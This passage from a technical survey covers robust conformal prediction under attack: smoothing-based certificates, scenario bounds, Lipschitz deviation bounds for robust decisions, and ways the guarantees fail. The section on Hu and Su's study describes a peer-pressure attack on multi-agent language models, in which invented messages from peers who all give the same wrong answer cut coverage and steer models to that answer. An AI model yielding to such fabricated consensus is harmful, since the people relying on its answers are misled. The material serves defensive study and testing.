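The guarantee rests on a proposition that restates the smoothing argument for 0/1 losses and adds a second way to calibrate. In the second method, the user runs many noisy copies of each calibration image instead of one, estimates the image's average loss, and raises that estimate by the smoothing bound and a margin for sampling error. The extra copies help when losses are unevenly spread across images. If 3.7% of images always have a loss of 1 and the rest always have 0, no attack can raise the average. With only one copy per image, the user can't detect this and has to allow for an increase to 10%. At test time, both methods need only one noisy copy for the approval decision.

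These are the ImageNet results with a ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. Each pair gives the share of images approved and the share both approved and correctly classified:

| Radius | Full certificate | Proxy | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8%, 60.0% | 72.9%, 56.8% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.1%, 56.1% | 56.1%, 48.5% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.9%, 53.6% | 46.3%, 41.7% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.7%, 47.6% | 29.0%, 28.0% | 0.26% |
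| 0.75 | 45.5%, 41.1% | None | – |

The proxy system takes 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, with 50 to determine the label by majority vote and one to approve it. At radius 0.14 it keeps most of the correct approvals, but at 0.50 it loses about 40% of them. At 0.75 the stricter level falls below 0.1%, which would take about 1,200 calibration images to satisfy even with no errors, but the experiments used 200 to 500.

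A user can also run the full certificate on the images that the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14 this fallback approved 72.4% of images, which is the 70.1% that the certificate approves on its own plus the 2.3% that the proxy may have falsely approved. The fallback therefore recovers the approvals that the proxy missed but doesn't remove its possible errors. It averaged 829 runs per image at radius 0.14 and 1,512 at radius 0.50, where the proxy rejected three quarters of the images.

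Calibrating with many copies helps most at large radii. With a vision transformer, 400 calibration images and 20,000 noisy copies of each, the proxy approved 49.8% of ImageNet images at radius 0.50, compared with 37.5% for the one-copy version. At radius 0.75, it approved 38.9%, while the one-copy version approved none. The full certificate approved 68.4% at radius 0.50 and 59.8% at radius 0.75.

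Under a gradient attack designed for smoothed classifiers, the one-copy proxy's false-approval rate on CIFAR-10 averaged below 1% at every nonzero radius where calibration succeeded. However, the 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, not as a share of approvals. On clean CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.12, the full certificate did not support about 6% of the proxy's approvals, and about 12% for cats and deer. This error rate may be acceptable for auditing a large dataset, but not where a single wrong approval could cause serious harm.

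### Counting the examples that shape the solution

All the methods above hold back some examples for calibration. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation based on random samples, gets a bound from the training examples themselves. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models trained by solving a convex optimisation problem. The paper's main example fits a band around a line, |y − wᵀx − b| ≤ γ. Training minimises the band's width plus penalties on the slopes w and on each example outside the band.

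Each example has an adversarial region, which contains every version of it that the adversary may produce, and the outcome may change as well as the input. The adversarial risk is the probability that the region of a new example doesn't lie entirely inside the band. To bound it, Campi and colleagues count the training examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

- some point of the example's adversarial region lies outside the band;
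- one of the points that training used for the example lies exactly on the edge of the band.

The adversarial complexity, s, is the number of training examples that do not lie safely inside the band. Removing the others would leave the band unchanged, so it depends on at most s of the N examples, and the rest behave somewhat like test data that fell inside it. With probability at least 1 − β over the training data, the adversarial risk lies between two limits that depend only on s, N and β. Both limits approach s/N as N grows. The guarantee requires that the examples be independent and that the outcome have a density given the input.

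Training on entire adversarial regions would impose infinitely many constraints, so the user picks a few perturbed points per example. The bound still covers the whole region because the first condition checks all of it. For a straight band and a ball-shaped region, this check only requires computing the distance to the band's nearest edge, which is a convex problem. For curved bands, the problem can be non-convex, which makes certification hard again.

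Campi and colleagues used data from a remotely piloted NASA aircraft at 5.5% scale that stalled repeatedly in test flights. The band predicts the lift coefficient from two angles of the aircraft to the airflow. Nobody attacked the aircraft, so the adversarial regions represent differences between flights. With 1,350 training examples and β = 0.0001, the results were:

| Training | Half-width of the band | Complexity s | Bounds on the adversarial risk |
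|---|---|---|---|
| Original points only | 0.127 | 108 | 4.8% to 12.0% |
| 15 perturbed points per example | 0.150 | 14 | 0.20% to 2.93% |

Making the band 18% wider reduced the upper bound by a factor of four. On 5,000 points from four other flights, the narrower band missed 1.92% and the wider one missed 0.34%. Campi and colleagues multiplied these rates by four to roughly estimate the adversarial risk, since four flights give about four draws from each region. The results, 7.6% and 1.36%, lie within the bounds, but this is weak confirmation because the multiplication is a heuristic.

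The general theory allows any decision, not just a band, and any loss that is convex in the decision. The risk is then the probability that some permitted perturbation pushes the loss above a chosen level t. Bounding this risk gives the quantile guarantee again, but with high probability over the data and without a separate calibration set. The convexity requirement rules out training a neural network end to end. Where the approach applies, the user can assess a stronger or weaker adversary without retraining, by enlarging or shrinking the regions and counting again.

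## From coverage to a bound on the deviation when the loss is Lipschitz

A user who already has a prediction region for the outcome can bound a loss without calibrating on losses. The user picks the action whose maximum loss over the region is smallest. If the loss is Lipschitz in the outcome, its Lipschitz constant limits how far this worst-case loss can be from the true loss.

### Choosing an action for the worst outcome in the region

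Let f(a, y) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y, and let U(x) be a prediction region for y. Robust optimisation chooses the action that solves

min over a of max over y′ ∈ U(x) of f(a, y′).

The value of this expression is the guaranteed cost. If U(x) contains the true outcome, the chosen action costs no more than that.

*Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) proposed conformal regions for this purpose. In its introductory example, the user divides one unit between two options, whose random costs have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5. The region is an ellipse that extends two standard deviations from the mean in every direction. An even split has the lowest worst-case cost, 1.73, compared with about 1.91 for a 10/90 split. Splitting helps because no point of the ellipse has both costs at their maximum of 2.

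Suppose a user knows only that the region has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, with α below 0.5, and wants a bound on the loss that holds with that probability. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that no rule does better than planning for the worst outcome in the region, under the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage.

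### The lemma and its proof

Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2023), in *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*, compare the guaranteed cost with the lowest cost that anyone could achieve by knowing the outcome in advance. The difference is the deviation:

Δ(x, y) = min over a of max over y′ ∈ U(x) of f(a, y′) − min over a of f(a, y).

Their Lemma 3.1 makes two assumptions. The region has coverage of at least 1 − α, and for every fixed action the cost is L-Lipschitz in the outcome, so |f(a, y) − f(a, y′)| ≤ L·d(y, y′) for a distance d. Then

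P(0 ≤ Δ(X, Y) ≤ L·diam(U(X))) ≥ 1 − α,

where the diameter, diam, is the largest distance between two points of the region.

To prove it, take an example whose true outcome y is in U(x). By coverage, such an example occurs with probability at least 1 − α. The rest of the proof involves no randomness.

1. For every action a, the highest cost over the region is at least f(a, y), because y is one of the outcomes in it. (**Coverage**)
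2. Taking the lowest value over a on both sides gives Δ ≥ 0.
3. Let a* be the best action for the true outcome. The guaranteed cost is at most the highest cost of a* over the region, since the robust rule could have chosen a*.
4. Therefore Δ is at most the largest value of f(a*, y′) − f(a*, y) over y′ ∈ U(x), which is at most L times the largest distance from y to a point of the region. (**Lipschitz condition**)
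5. Since y is itself in the region, that distance is at most diam(U(x)). (**Coverage**)

The lower bound doesn't need the Lipschitz condition. The lemma also bounds regret, which is the loss of the chosen action minus the loss of the best action in hindsight. When the region covers the outcome, the chosen action's loss lies between the hindsight loss and the guaranteed maximum loss, so the regret is at most Δ.

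If U(x) is a ball of radius 0.8 and L = 3, the diameter is 1.6 and the bound is 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. For example, suppose a company needs three tonnes of a material. It can buy now at 22 per tonne or wait and pay tomorrow's price, which a model forecasts at 20 with a region from 19.2 to 20.8. Waiting costs at most 3 × 20.8 = 62.4 and buying now costs 66, so the company waits. If the price turns out to be 19.2, the cost is 57.6 and the deviation is exactly 4.8, so the constant in the lemma can't be improved in general.

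The bound is often loose, however. In the example of Johnstone and Cox, the ellipse has a diameter of 4.9 and L = 1, so the lemma bounds the deviation by 4.9. No outcome in the ellipse has a hindsight cost below −2, so the deviation cannot exceed 1.73 + 2 = 3.73.

### A region around the received input

Sometimes the unknown quantity is the clean input itself. A drone acts on a sensor reading of its distance to a wall, but the cost of its action depends on the true distance. Let ℓ(x) be the loss of a fixed action when the clean input is x, and let V(x̃) be a region around the received input. If V(x̃) contains x with probability at least 1 − α, and ℓ is L-Lipschitz in the input, then with that probability

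0 ≤ max over x′ ∈ V(x̃) of ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) ≤ L·diam(V(x̃)).

The proof is the same, with the clean input in place of the outcome. Suppose the reading is 5.0 metres, the error is at most 0.1 metres and the Lipschitz constant L is 3 per metre. The region runs from 4.9 to 5.1 metres, and the worst-case loss over it exceeds the loss at the true distance by at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

With a known norm ball, containment is certain, so the bound holds for every input, not just for a share 1 − α of them. Suppose instead that the operator calibrates the region on benign noise, comparing 99 sensor readings with precise measurements and using the 90th smallest error, 0.1 metres, as the radius. The region then contains the true distance with 90% probability as long as new errors resemble the old ones. An adversary who shifts every reading by 0.15 metres puts the true distance outside the region every time.

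Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, used the same condition in the other direction to show that an attack of size r can raise the loss by at most L·r above its clean value. For the networks they tested, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave a value of at least 10¹² for the network's output, which is too large to be useful. The largest gradient of the loss found on CIFAR-10 test images was 85.2 for an undefended network and 9.2 for the best-defended one. Values of L this small would give useful bounds, but these figures are only lower limits on L, because an untested image may have a larger gradient. A user can avoid estimating L by calibrating worst-case losses directly, as Bates and colleagues suggested in 2021.

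### When an attacker moves the forecast

The 2023 lemma assumes that the region covers the outcome at the input the system receives. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, point out that earlier work on robust decisions from forecasts, including that of Patel and colleagues, treats this input as correct. In practice it may be inaccurate, for example when a regional weather record is used for one site or when patients report their own use of a medicine. They train a linear predictor against the worst disturbance of its inputs. A user who wants to keep the coverage guarantee can enlarge the region instead.

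Let g be the predictor and let the score be the distance ‖y − g(x)‖, with calibrated threshold q. Assume that g is K-Lipschitz in the input and that ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r. For a clean example that the ordinary region covers,

‖y − g(x̃)‖ ≤ ‖y − g(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖ ≤ q + K·r.

The ball of radius q + K·r around g(x̃) therefore contains y. Its diameter is 2(q + K·r), so the lemma gives

P(0 ≤ Δ(x̃, Y) ≤ 2L(q + K·r) for every x̃ ∈ B(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

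where Δ(x̃, Y) uses the enlarged region. With q = 0.8, L = 3, K = 2 and r = 0.1, the radius is 1.0 and the bound is 6.0. The attack accounts for 2LKr = 1.2 of this. The threshold was calibrated on clean inputs, so the adversary may choose x̃ last.

K is the Lipschitz constant of the predictor with respect to its input, while L is the Lipschitz constant of the cost with respect to the outcome. For linear regression, K is the largest factor by which the coefficient matrix can stretch a vector, which is easy to compute. Networks like those in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* have a known K by design.

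Without the enlargement, the guaranteed cost can be too low. Suppose tomorrow's price will be 20.7, inside the clean region of 19.2 to 20.8. An attacker moves the forecast from 20 to 19.8, which shifts the unenlarged region to 19.0–20.6. The "worst-case" cost of waiting is now 61.8, but the company would pay 62.1. The enlarged region, 18.8 to 20.8, gives a correct limit of 62.4. The attack could also change the decision. If the fixed price were 20.65 per tonne, or 61.95 in total, the company would buy now given the clean forecast but wait given the attacked one.

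The Lipschitz condition limits this error too. If the ordinary region covers the clean example, the outcome lies within K·r of the unenlarged ball, so the true cost exceeds the computed worst case by at most L·K·r, here 0.6. A user who can't change the optimisation software can therefore add 0.6 to its output. Optimising over the enlarged region gives a limit that is never higher and sometimes lower.

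### Jumps in the cost and missed outcomes

Many real costs have no finite Lipschitz constant. If a delivery later than 20 minutes incurs a penalty of 100, an outcome region from 19.99 to 20.01 minutes leaves the cost uncertain by 100, even though its diameter is only 0.02 minutes. Coverage still ensures that the worst-case cost is at least the true cost, because that half of the lemma doesn't use the Lipschitz condition. But the user can't infer from a small region that the two costs are close.

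The lemma also does not bound the deviation for outcomes outside the region. With α = 0.1, the deviation may be at most 4.8 in 90% of cases, while the loss in the rest could still be in the thousands. If the Lipschitz condition holds for all outcomes, the true cost exceeds the guaranteed cost by at most L times the distance from the outcome to the region, but calibration does not limit that distance. A user with rare but ruinous losses needs a bound on the expected loss, or a much smaller α.

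A large diameter is the most common problem, and it gets worse as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Suppose a route planner forecasts travel times for 9,867 road segments, and every forecast is off by 0.1 minutes. The error vector then has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √9,867, or about 9.9. If no route uses more than 100 segments, the total travel time has a Lipschitz constant of √100 = 10 in the vector of segment times. A ball of radius 9.9 has a diameter of 19.8, so the bound is 10 × 19.8, or almost 200 minutes. The actual errors along one route add up to at most 10 minutes, and the bound is so much larger mainly because most of the ball's radius comes from segments that the route doesn't use.

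### Routing traffic through Manhattan

Patel and colleagues tested robust decisions on a road network representing Manhattan, with 4,584 junctions and 9,867 segments. A generative model forecasts rainfall from radar images, and rain multiplies each segment's normal travel cost. The planner decides what share of the traffic between two random points to send along each segment.

Patel and colleagues call their method conformal-predict-then-optimise (CPO). It draws several possible cost vectors from the generative model and scores an outcome by its distance to the nearest one, so the region is a union of balls of equal radius. The optimiser finds the worst outcome for the current plan in each ball, takes the worst of these, adjusts the plan to reduce the cost under that outcome, and repeats. The search requires the cost to be convex in the action and concave in the outcome, though the lemma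 doesn't.

| Region | Uses the forecast | Coverage | Average guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | No | 94% | 7,863 |
| Ellipsoid | No | 94% | 7,039 |
| Box | Yes | 93% | 34,559 |
| Ellipsoid | Yes | 92% | 8,808 |
| Union of balls (CPO) | Yes | 94% | 4,171 |

CPO's guaranteed cost was 41% below the next best, at about the same coverage. The coverage figures come from 128 test cases and the costs from only 10. Patel and colleagues don't report the cost with known travel times, so the deviation is unknown.

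The shape of the region also changed the plan. With the box, the plan sent all the traffic along one path, while with CPO it spread the traffic over several. With a box, each segment's worst-case cost is the same whatever the plan, so the planner finds the shortest path under these worst-case costs. With a ball of radius q, the worst case is the forecast cost plus q times the Euclidean length of the vector of traffic shares. That length is 10 for one route of 100 segments and 5 for an even split over four separate routes of 100 segments, so spreading the traffic lowers the worst case.

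The lemma doesn't explain CPO's advantage well, because its bound depends on the region's diameter, not its volume. Two discs of radius 0.2 with centres 3 apart have a combined area of 0.25, while the smallest single disc that contains both has an area of 9.1. Both regions have a diameter of 3.4, so the lemma gives the same bound for each. With linear costs, as here, filling the gap between the discs doesn't change even the exact worst case, since a linear function still reaches its maximum on one of the discs. CPO gains only when its outer boundary is tighter than that of a box or ellipsoid.

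A second test used six simulated distributions, and the planner packed items of uncertain value into a knapsack with limited capacity. CPO had the highest guaranteed value in five and tied for the highest in the sixth. For a distribution with two crescent-shaped clusters, its guaranteed value was 0.15, compared with 0.38 for a planner who knew the true values. The four box and ellipsoid methods guaranteed 0, the value of an empty knapsack.

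None of these tests included an attack on the radar images. Protecting CPO against one would require finding a limit K·r on how far the attack can move each sampled cost vector, then enlarging every ball by that amount. Such a limit is hard to find here because the generative model has no known Lipschitz constant and the travel cost grows exponentially with rainfall.

### Linear control, where the cost can become infinite

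*Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) applied the idea to machines whose behaviour follows linear equations. A neural network predicts the equations' coefficients from the machine's design, for example the dimensions of a wing, and a conformal ball around the prediction covers the true coefficients. The action is a controller, and the loss is the sum of control effort and deviations from a target state over an infinite time horizon. If the controller fails to stabilise the machine, the loss is infinite, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all machines and controllers.

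The method therefore considers only controllers that stabilise every machine in the ball. Step 3 of the proof then fails, because the best controller for the true machine may not stabilise another machine in the ball, in which case the robust rule could not have chosen it. Patel and colleagues replace L·diam(U) with a function that is zero if the region contains only the true coefficients and never decreases as the region grows. With probability at least 1 − α, the regret lies between zero and the value of this function. The function also depends on the unknown true coefficients, so the result is more useful as a reason to prefer small regions than as a numerical bound for planning.

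Calibration is also difficult because engineers can only estimate a machine's true coefficients from its movements. Patel and colleagues prove that a ball covers the true coefficients at least as often as it covers the estimates if the estimation errors are Gaussian and the true coefficients are more likely to be just inside the edge of the ball than just outside it.

They tested 1,000 machines of each of five types. The table compares their method with H∞ control, a classical robust method, at one of its two tested settings. Regret is the median, as a share of the best possible cost, among the cases where the controller was stable:

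| System | Conformal: regret | Conformal: unstable | H∞: regret | H∞: unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing | 0.1% | 26.7% | not reported | 89.1% |
| Load positioning | 0.1% | 7.2% | 22.9% | 39.8% |
| Rotating pendulum | 14.6% | 66.6% | 10.6% | 67.3% |
| Direct-current power grid | 0.0% | 40.7% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Nuclear plant | 24.1% | 55.5% | 553.4% | 53.4% |

The conformal controllers usually had low regret when they were stable, but on four of the five systems more than a quarter were unstable. True coefficients falling outside the ball can't be the main reason, because at 90% coverage a controller that stabilised every machine in the ball would fail on at most 10% of machines. The search must often have ended with a controller that didn't stabilise the whole ball, and for some balls there may be no controller that does. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient algorithm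 is known for keeping the search within the stabilising controllers. They expect this to matter little in practice, but the instability rates suggest that it does matter.

### Shaping the region to the decision

A region can be large in directions that don't affect the decision, so later work chooses the region's shape according to the cost. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) use regions with flat sides, train the directions of the sides to minimise the guaranteed cost, and then set the region's size on fresh calibration data. When they reused the training data for this last step in a four-dimensional test, coverage fell below the 90% target.

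In one simulated task, the user divides a budget between two options with uncertain linear costs. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Region | Coverage | Area | Guaranteed cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | 90.2% | 1.13 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Conformal ball | 90.2% | 1.05 | 0.178 | 0.034 |
| Union of balls | 89.6% | 0.60 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Flat sides, trained for small area | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
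| Flat sides, trained for low cost | 89.8% | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.032 |

Training for low cost instead of small area more than halved the guaranteed cost, although it produced a larger region. Its advantage over the union of balls is less certain, since the guaranteed cost varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.048 and 0.075. In a task about order quantities, the union of balls did better. The plain box had the lowest regret in the table, so a lower guaranteed cost doesn't necessarily mean a better decision for the outcome that actually occurs.

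*Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) calibrates regret instead of forecast error. In a linear problem, some corner of the set of permitted actions is always optimal. A forecast error causes regret only if it makes a different corner look best, so a small error can cause high regret and a large one can cause none.

The obvious score is the regret of the action that the forecast recommends. The score's calibrated threshold limits that action's regret, but the user can't use the resulting region to find a better action. If the recommended action is best for some cost vector, it is still best when all the costs are multiplied by 1,000. Both vectors therefore belong to the region, and scaling further can make the regret of any other action arbitrarily large.

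Zhao and colleagues avoid this with SPO+, an upper bound on regret that Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced in 2022. Let η be its calibrated threshold and Γ the gap in forecast cost between the best and second-best corners. With probability at least 1 − α, the recommended action has regret of at most η − 2Γ, or zero if that is negative. If η = 5, the bound is 1 when Γ = 2 and zero when Γ is 2.5 or more, in which case the user can keep the recommended action without robust optimisation. On a knapsack problem, choosing the action with the lowest worst-case regret reduced the 95th percentile of regret by 9.1% and the average of the worst 5% by 13.1%, compared with following the forecast.

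This guarantee also assumes clean inputs, but the SPO+ score allows a correction. If an attack moves the forecast by at most K·r, the score rises by at most 2DKr, where D is the diameter of the set of permitted actions. The recommended action's regret under attack is then at most η + 2DKr, with the same probability. This correction would not work with exact regret as the score, because a tiny change in the forecast can switch the recommended action.

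The best region for a decision may include unlikely outcomes. If a treatment works equally well for three diseases, including all three in the region doesn't lower the guaranteed benefit. Kiyani and colleagues prove that an optimal region consists of every outcome for which the chosen action achieves at least a certain utility. Its coverage also varies between inputs and is higher where extra coverage reduces utility only a little. Their algorithm estimates such regions from a model's probabilities and calibrates a single number, so coverage holds even if the probabilities are wrong.

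All these guarantees are averages over actions, so they can hide a dangerous action. Suppose that 95% of patients get monitoring and 5% get surgery, and that the promised utility fails for 8% of the first group and 48% of the second. The overall failure rate is 10%, as promised. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require the failure rate to be at most α for each action. This is difficult because the regions determine the actions, and therefore the groups in which coverage must hold. Their method calibrates a threshold for each action.

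An attacker can exploit the average guarantee by influencing which action the system takes. Even if an enlarged region keeps the overall miss rate at 10%, an attacker could make every surgery fail by steering the missed patients towards surgery and the others away from it.

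## How the guarantees fail and how to test for it

The guarantees above depend on conditions that the defender can't observe at run time, such as how much an attacker has perturbed an input. When a condition fails, the system still returns regions that look normal. The defender can detect the failure by checking the regions against true labels that arrive later, or by attacking the system before an adversary does.

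### Perturbations outside the assumed set

A region certified for an ℓ2 radius of 0.125 has no guarantee at radius 0.2. It also has none against an attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.55. The defender never sees the clean input x, so they can't tell at test time whether the perturbation exceeds the certified radius.

Coverage may fall only gradually as attacks exceed the budget. Suppose the defender added M to the threshold q, but attacks can raise scores by a larger M′. The true label then stays in the region whenever its clean score is at most q + M − M′. In the running example with M = 0.15 and M′ = 0.27, this cut-off is 0.62 + 0.15 − 0.27 = 0.50. About 81% of clean scores were at most 0.50, so coverage should still be about 81%.

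A perturbation can also change the correct answer. An attacker allowed to replace two words in a product review can change "good" to "poor", but the region is still built to contain the label of the original review. The defender can test for this by asking people to label perturbed examples, and should reduce the perturbation budget if these labels often differ from the original ones.

Some attacks don't change the input at all. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied language models that see other models' answers before giving their own, as happens in systems where several models confer. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and multiple-choice questions from two standard test sets. The experiment had three steps:

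1. Each model answered the questions alone, and Hu and Su calibrated ordinary 90% regions on these answers. The score was one minus the answer's probability.
2. Each model saw the same questions again, followed by six invented messages in which named peers all chose the same wrong answer. The messages gave no reasons.
3. Hu and Su measured how often the regions still contained the correct answer, averaging over 2,000 random splits into calibration and test halves.

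With one threshold for all four models, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. Giving one of the peers a senior job title made almost no difference. When the peers disagreed with one another, or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the result as a single predictor. Its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%, but the loss was very uneven. The table groups questions by the probability that the predictor gave the correct answer before it saw any peers:

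| Questions, from least to most confident | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| 10% to 20% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 100% | 70.7% |
| 40% to 70% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Top 30% | 100% | 97.3% |

The second row is what Hu and Su call the targeted band. Correct answers there had only just enough probability to enter the region, so a small drop removed them. Coverage in the lowest tenth improved because the predictor already gave high probability to a wrong answer on those questions, and the peers shifted some of it away. The 47% figure is rough because the 300 questions leave only about 15 in the band in each test half, and coverage there varied between splits with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

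The shared threshold may have caused the loss of coverage. It was extremely loose, admitting any answer with a probability of at least 0.0004, because three of the models often assigned almost no probability to the correct answer. Hu and Su therefore calibrated a separate threshold for each model. Coverage under pressure rose from 34% to 61% for Qwen but fell from 99% to 72% for Llama, whose coverage had been high only because the shared threshold was too loose for it. Mistral reached 74%, and only Gemma stayed at 90%.

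Separate thresholds correct for differences between the models, but each is still based on a model answering alone, so it doesn't account for how far peers move the score. Qwen and Gemma gave the correct answer similar average probabilities when alone (0.77 and 0.75), but wrong peers lowered Qwen's average by 0.75 and Gemma's by 0.15.

Weighted calibration, a standard correction for changes in the input distribution, didn't help either. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the test inputs, but here the questions were the same, so all the weights were equal. A defender could count the peers' messages as part of the input, but the attacker can rewrite those messages after the defender has estimated the weights.

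Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90.0% overall and 83.9% in the targeted band, while the average region grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The defender has to anticipate the pressure, though. Larger regions also mean that a system which acts by itself only when the region holds one answer must ask a person more often. Such a system acted by itself on 44.6% of questions with clean calibration and no pressure, but on 3.6% of the pressured questions after calibration under pressure.

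### Misses concentrated on a few inputs

An attacker who wants to avoid detection can leave most inputs alone. Hu and Su tested attackers who didn't know the correct answers and could put pressure on only 10% of the questions:

| How the attacker chooses questions | Loss of coverage on the chosen questions |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | 40.2 points (92.2% to 51.9%) |
| Largest prediction regions | 37.9 points |
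| Lowest confidence of a separate model | 36.4 points |
| At random | 14.3 points |

In the first row, overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, because a loss of 40 points on a tenth of the questions lowers the average by 4 points. A user with 99 calibration examples would hardly notice the drop, since coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 points even without an attack.

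Misses can also be concentrated in hard cases when there is no attacker. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that regions can reach 90% marginal coverage while covering only the easy cases. It proposes calibrating so that coverage holds approximately at each level of the classifier's confidence and each rank of the true label. This makes coverage more even on clean inputs but doesn't address attacks.

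In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li found the same problem in prediction regions for types of network traffic. Overall coverage was close to the 95% target, but coverage of one rare attack type was only 48%, and more calibration data didn't fix it. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage from 48% to 98% on one dataset and from 60% to 94% on another. Each class then needs at least 19 calibration examples of its own for a 95% target. The calibration data must also include the perturbation, which is why Li's thresholds worked and the separate thresholds for language models didn't.

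Methods with the containment property give some protection to every group. If the ordinary region covers 87% of low-confidence inputs when they are clean, the robust region covers at least 87% of them under any permitted perturbation, because every example covered when clean stays covered. An attacker therefore can't create a new weak group, although groups with poor clean coverage may still have poor coverage under attack. RCP1 and calibration-side bounds don't have this property, so an attacker may be able to shift misses onto a chosen group while overall coverage stays at 90%.

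### Noise that the adversary can predict

RCP1 guarantees coverage on average over the noise that the system adds to each test input. Programmers often fix the random seed to make results reproducible, and an attacker who obtains the code can then generate the same noise. For that attacker, the system is an ordinary network applied to x̃ plus a known vector, so a normal gradient attack works on it.

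Coverage on clean inputs holds even when the noise is fixed, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, so monitoring it won't reveal this failure. A better check is to submit the same input twice and compare the scores. If they are identical to the last digit, the noise is probably fixed.

The remedy is to draw the noise from an unpredictable source after the input has arrived, and to limit how often anyone can resubmit an input. A defender who can't do this needs a region that is a fixed function of the input, such as one from a verifier or a Lipschitz network. (RSCP has a gap even with fresh noise, because it ignores sampling error.)

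### Regions that grow or shrink under attack

Liu and colleagues trained some networks only on clean images, and under attack the ordinary prediction regions from these networks contained nearly every label. RSCP's regions did too at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, four times the radius in its original CIFAR tests. Coverage stayed good in both cases, so anyone looking only at coverage would have judged both results a success.

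Robust coverage doesn't limit region size, so an attacker can make the regions too large to be useful without causing any misses. Bao and colleagues designed their attack to do this. If large regions go to a human reviewer, the attacker can also overwhelm the reviewer with cases.

If the score is Lipschitz in the input, a user can calculate in advance how large the region can become under attack. The robust region includes label y when s(x̃, y) ≤ q + M, and an attack can lower a score by at most M. Any label in the region under attack must therefore have a clean score of at most q + 2M. With q = 0.62 and M = 0.15, this limit is 0.92, which corresponds to a clean probability of 0.08. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for fox, no permitted attack can add "fox", so the region never has more than two labels. Averaging the number of labels that meet this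 limit over held-out clean examples gives an upper bound on the average region size under attack.

A region can also contain only a wrong answer. When the wrong peers in Hu and Su's study changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, this happened in 12.1% of cases. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, it was 71.4%. A system that acts whenever the region contains a single answer would have acted on the attacker's answer in those cases. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the combined predictor's rate to 1.9%, but also reduced the share of pressured questions that the system handled by itself from 9.2% to 2.6%.

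### Drifted or poisoned calibration data

Robust methods start from the ordinary method's coverage on clean data. If the clean data have drifted so that ordinary coverage is 84% instead of 90%, a containment method preserves 84%. Low coverage on recent, unattacked labelled inputs indicates drift, and the usual remedy is to recalibrate on recent data.

Reweighting the old calibration data can fail badly when the change is large. Li compared the two remedies on network traffic with random changes to the features that an attacker controls. The target was 95%, and these results are for the smaller of two perturbation sizes:

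| Dataset | Clean threshold | Weighted calibration | Calibration on perturbed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

At the larger size, weighted coverage on RT-IoT2022 was 16%, 73% and 64% in three runs. Li attributes this to how few clean examples resembled the perturbed ones, which put almost all the weight on a handful of calibration scores. Recalibrating restored coverage, but on CIC-IDS-2018 the average region then contained 4.2 of the five labels, because the network often ranked the true label third or lower and changing the threshold does not change that ranking.

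Poisoned calibration data also cause low coverage on clean inputs, because the attacker tries to lower the threshold. Measuring coverage on a small labelled set that the attacker can't reach will reveal the problem. The defender can also plan for poisoning if there is a known limit k on how many calibration examples the attacker could alter. The method in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* considers every calibration set that could have been the clean one, given up to k permitted changes, and uses the highest threshold that any of them would give. The true clean set is one of them, so this threshold is at least as high as the clean one and coverage is at least 1 − α.

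If altered scores could have had any value, the calculation is simple. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the defender takes the (90 + k)-th smallest received score instead of the 90th. For k = 5 this is the 95th, and for k = 10 the threshold is infinite and the region is trivial. If no score could have moved by more than M, raising the ordinary threshold by M is always enough, as with Lipschitz networks. For flipped labels, the defender considers the scores that the other labels would have had. The method finds the exact threshold with an integer program. (Contaminated fractions placed at random need a smaller correction, as described earlier.)

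### Attacking the system before someone else does

A test should attack the whole procedure from the received input to the returned region, including any preprocessing, the added noise, the score and the threshold. The attack has to push the true label out of the region, which changing the classifier's top guess may not do.

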